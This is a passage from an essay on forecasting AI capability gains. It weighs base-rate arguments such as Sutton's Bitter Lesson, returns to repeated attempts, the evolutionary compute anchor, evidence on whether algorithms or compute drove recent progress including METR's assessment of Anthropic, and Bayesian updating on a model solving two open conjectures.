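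A fixed set of problems removes this difficulty but leaves the question of which scale to use. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no measure of AI ability on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Suppose a model's chance of solving a certain kind of problem rises tenfold every year, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and finally 100%. On an ordinary scale, the chance rises by about 10 percentage points over the first three years and by 90 in the fourth, while on a log scale progress is steady, so the same data can support a forecast of either sudden or gradual change.

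### Have general methods that use more compute always won?

A more ambitious base-rate argument uses the history of AI as its comparison group. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as fields where general methods that use a lot of computation won. If such methods have usually won, they should win in the next field too.

Four wins in Sutton's four cases are very weak evidence about the true win rate, because he chose the cases to illustrate a lesson. An author who looks for wins will find four of them whether the true rate is 90% or 30%. If someone had picked the fields at random, four wins would be fairly strong evidence, and a forecaster who started by treating every rate as equally likely would put the chance of a fifth win at 5/6, or 83%.

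Games have exact rules and a clear winner, and speech and vision had large collections of examples with known answers. Drug discovery had neither, and cheaper search did not stop its productivity from falling. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over part of that time, the number of candidate molecules chemists could make in a year rose by a factor of hundreds, and the cost of screening them fell about tenfold. Scannell and colleagues proposed a bias towards brute-force screening as one cause of the decline. A molecule that does well in a screen can still fail in patients, and the trials that would show this did not get cheaper.

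Go shows that compute may not be enough even with a perfect test of success. With 250 moves in each position, a thousandfold increase in computation adds only 1.25 plies to a full-width search, or 2.5 with ideal pruning. The rollouts and learned networks that eventually worked also used a lot of computation, so Sutton can fairly count Go as a win for methods that use computation. But that category also includes Deep Blue's method, and a forecaster in 1997 who expected that method to succeed at Go once computers got cheaper would have been wrong.

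Sutton's argument rests on a mechanism as well as a count of cases. Computing gets cheaper, while the amount of knowledge researchers can build in by hand grows slowly. This supports a prediction about which kind of method will eventually do best in a field where computing can generate useful feedback, but it is little help in predicting when that will happen or in judging whether a particular field provides such feedback.

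### Will each tenfold increase in effort keep solving more?

A second argument uses Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns. If each tenfold increase in effort solves about as many problems as the last, we can extrapolate from past progress.

In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that computational number theorists sometimes use the falling cost of computing to predict, with reasonable accuracy, the year a problem will be solved. His example was writing whole numbers as the sum of three cubes. Researchers know roughly how much computation each number should need, and every increase in computing power settles a few more. The search method stays the same, and its eventual success is not in doubt.

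A language model may have no chance of solving some problems, however many attempts it makes. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 open problems, and that ten attempts at each problem solve 10 of them, a hundred attempts solve 20, a thousand solve 30 and ten thousand solve 40. The other 60 need an idea that this model never produces, so further attempts solve nothing more. This limit can't be seen in the first four results. Extending their trend would predict 50 solutions after a hundred thousand attempts at each problem and all 100 after ten billion.

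Now suppose a new model can also produce the missing idea for 40 of the remaining 60 problems, and that these are spread over the same range of difficulty. It solves 20 problems with ten attempts at each and 40 with a hundred, so each tenfold increase in attempts now brings 20 more solutions instead of 10. If the new model had only become ten times more likely to succeed on the original 40 problems, it would have moved one step along the old line. Because it can solve new problems, both the slope and the ceiling are higher. Past returns to extra attempts can't be used to predict either change, because they come from the old model's policy.

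Something like this seems to have happened on two of Bloom's conjectures. Astra solved them in all ten of its attempts, while the four older models tried each problem once and failed every time. If those models had a 50% chance on each attempt, all eight would fail only 0.4% of the time. Astra was therefore much better at these two problems. We can't tell from one attempt per problem whether the older models had a small chance of solving them or none.

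The same uncertainty applies to the 56 conjectures that Astra failed to solve. If each had a 1% chance of being solved per attempt, all 172 attempts would still fail about 18% of the time. A few hundred attempts at each, costing several million dollars, would solve most of them if the chance is 1% and none if it is zero.

Litt's interview also shows how quickly AI can start to succeed on a group of problems that seemed hopeless. In January, he said that a model asked to look for interesting examples in algebraic geometry would "basically fail 100% of the time", and he expected longer runs to produce more attempts but not better ideas. Six months later, Fable found such an example, the Jacobian counterexample. Litt had described the January models accurately and had said they might improve soon, but using his remark as a base rate for July would have been badly wrong.

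### Does evolution show that blind search is enough?

The third argument relies on a single case. It holds that engineers with enough computing power should be able to produce human intelligence, because evolution produced it through a process that involved no understanding.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They objected that people could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, a large enough universe would contain observers, and all of them would find that it had evolved on their own planet. Planets where it failed to evolve have no observers to report the failure, which makes this the most extreme form of the missing-failures problem.

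How much the objection weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-indication assumption, a theory is more probable the more observers like us it predicts. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily and largely restores the argument. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. In a large universe, the theory that intelligence evolves easily and the theory that it doesn't then predict nearly the same experience, so our own evolution is little evidence for either.

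Humans had to evolve intelligence for anyone to ask how likely that was, so Shulman and Bostrom looked at animals whose intelligence our existence did not guarantee. Octopuses and crows can both solve fairly complex problems, and the last ancestor humans shared with octopuses was a simple creature that lived over 500 million years ago. Flexible behaviour has therefore evolved from simple nervous systems more than once, which suggests that this step was not extremely unlikely. The comparison does not cover the steps before that ancestor, or the final step to human-level intelligence, which happened once.

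They also considered timing, using a model that the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson had developed. Suppose intelligence requires n very unlikely steps in order. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps are spread evenly on average, and the time left over at the end is about as long as the gaps between them. With a habitable period of T years, each gap averages

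T / (n + 1)

If Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years and has one billion left, then n, the number of hard steps, is four or five. We can't use the model to infer how unlikely the steps were, because a step that normally takes 100 billion years and one that takes a billion times longer produce the same timing on planets where every step occurs. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect either leaves the evolutionary argument intact or moderately weakens it, depending on which principle is right.

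Even if evolution shows that blind search can work, it would take an enormous amount of computation. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed. She assumed about 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with a brain performing about 10^4 operations a second, over roughly a billion years, which gives a total of about 10^41 operations. She gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast because she thought engineers would probably need far less computation.

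Her figure is also the number of operations in one successful run. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a thousand, the c/p formula gives an expected total of 10^44 operations.

Calling evolution "blind" is also slightly misleading. Natural selection has no foresight, but it keeps the organisms that reproduce best and builds on them, much as FunSearch builds on its highest-scoring programs.

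### How much recent progress came from more search?

Current AI was developed with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations, a million billion times less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. This is partly because language models learn from human writing, so they start from what evolution and human culture have already found.

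The statement covers most of the year's models, including some of the best, but the largest may have used more, as one commenter noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread.

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Such progress improves the policy without a matching increase in computation. "Algorithms" here may include better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the proportions may differ in the largest models.

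Some recent progress comes from using more computation on each problem. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. These models had to learn in training how to use their long chains of reasoning, so this progress comes from both more search and a better policy. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) adds that some recent models keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they ever used in training. Tests with a small computation budget can therefore miss results that these models would achieve with a larger one.

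Computing power and algorithms are also hard to separate because companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which is itself a search. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gave most of the credit for progress to algorithms.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of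 the speedup to help from AI.

The choice of comparison group also matters. METR's main calculation gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, and it could be as low as 1.1 with other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's most recent internal models, which outsiders can't see, had raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

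Readers also can't see most of the other evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But the published benchmark figures are only part of the basis for those conclusions, and readers have to trust METR's judgment of the rest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

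(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Doubling the pace through labour alone requires 3.5 times as much useful research labour. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, it only needs to double its labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. After allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

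He attributes a good part of the speed-up to running more experiments. He and METR agree that the resulting models are better, but disagree about how much of the improvement came from more capable researchers, human or AI, and how much from a larger search through training methods. The redacted evidence might settle the question. So far, better policies seem to explain more of the recent progress than extra attempts with the same policy, but nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate how much more.

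### How far should one success move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster in August 2026 had two theories about how the next model would do on problems like Bloom's. The pessimistic theory was that it would solve 0.1% of them with one attempt at each, and the optimistic theory was that it would solve 3%. The forecaster gave the optimistic theory a 10% chance and so expected about 0.3 solutions among the 68 conjectures.

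Astra then solved two conjectures. The chance of exactly two solutions is about 0.2% under the pessimistic theory and 27% under the optimistic one, so the result is about 130 times more likely if the optimistic theory is true. The forecaster multiplies the optimistic theory's original odds of 1 to 9 by 130, which gives about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. The expected number of solutions among another 68 similar conjectures rises from 0.3 to 1.9.

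That is a large change from two successes, and it is justified because the forecaster knows about the 66 failures. Suppose a company announced two solutions and later disclosed that it had tried 2,000 such problems. The pessimistic theory predicts two solutions in 2,000 and the optimistic one predicts 60, so the forecaster should become almost certain that the pessimistic theory is right. If the company never says how many problems it tried, the forecaster has to guess, and whether the two solutions should raise or lower the forecast depends on that guess.

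The new estimate applies to Astra's first attempts at new problems of the same kind. It is too high for a second attempt, with the same budget, at the conjectures Astra failed to solve, because Astra has already solved the easiest ones. It may be too low for the next model. The four older models' scores of zero would have given almost no hint that Astra would solve two conjectures, and Astra's score may predict its successor's just as poorly.
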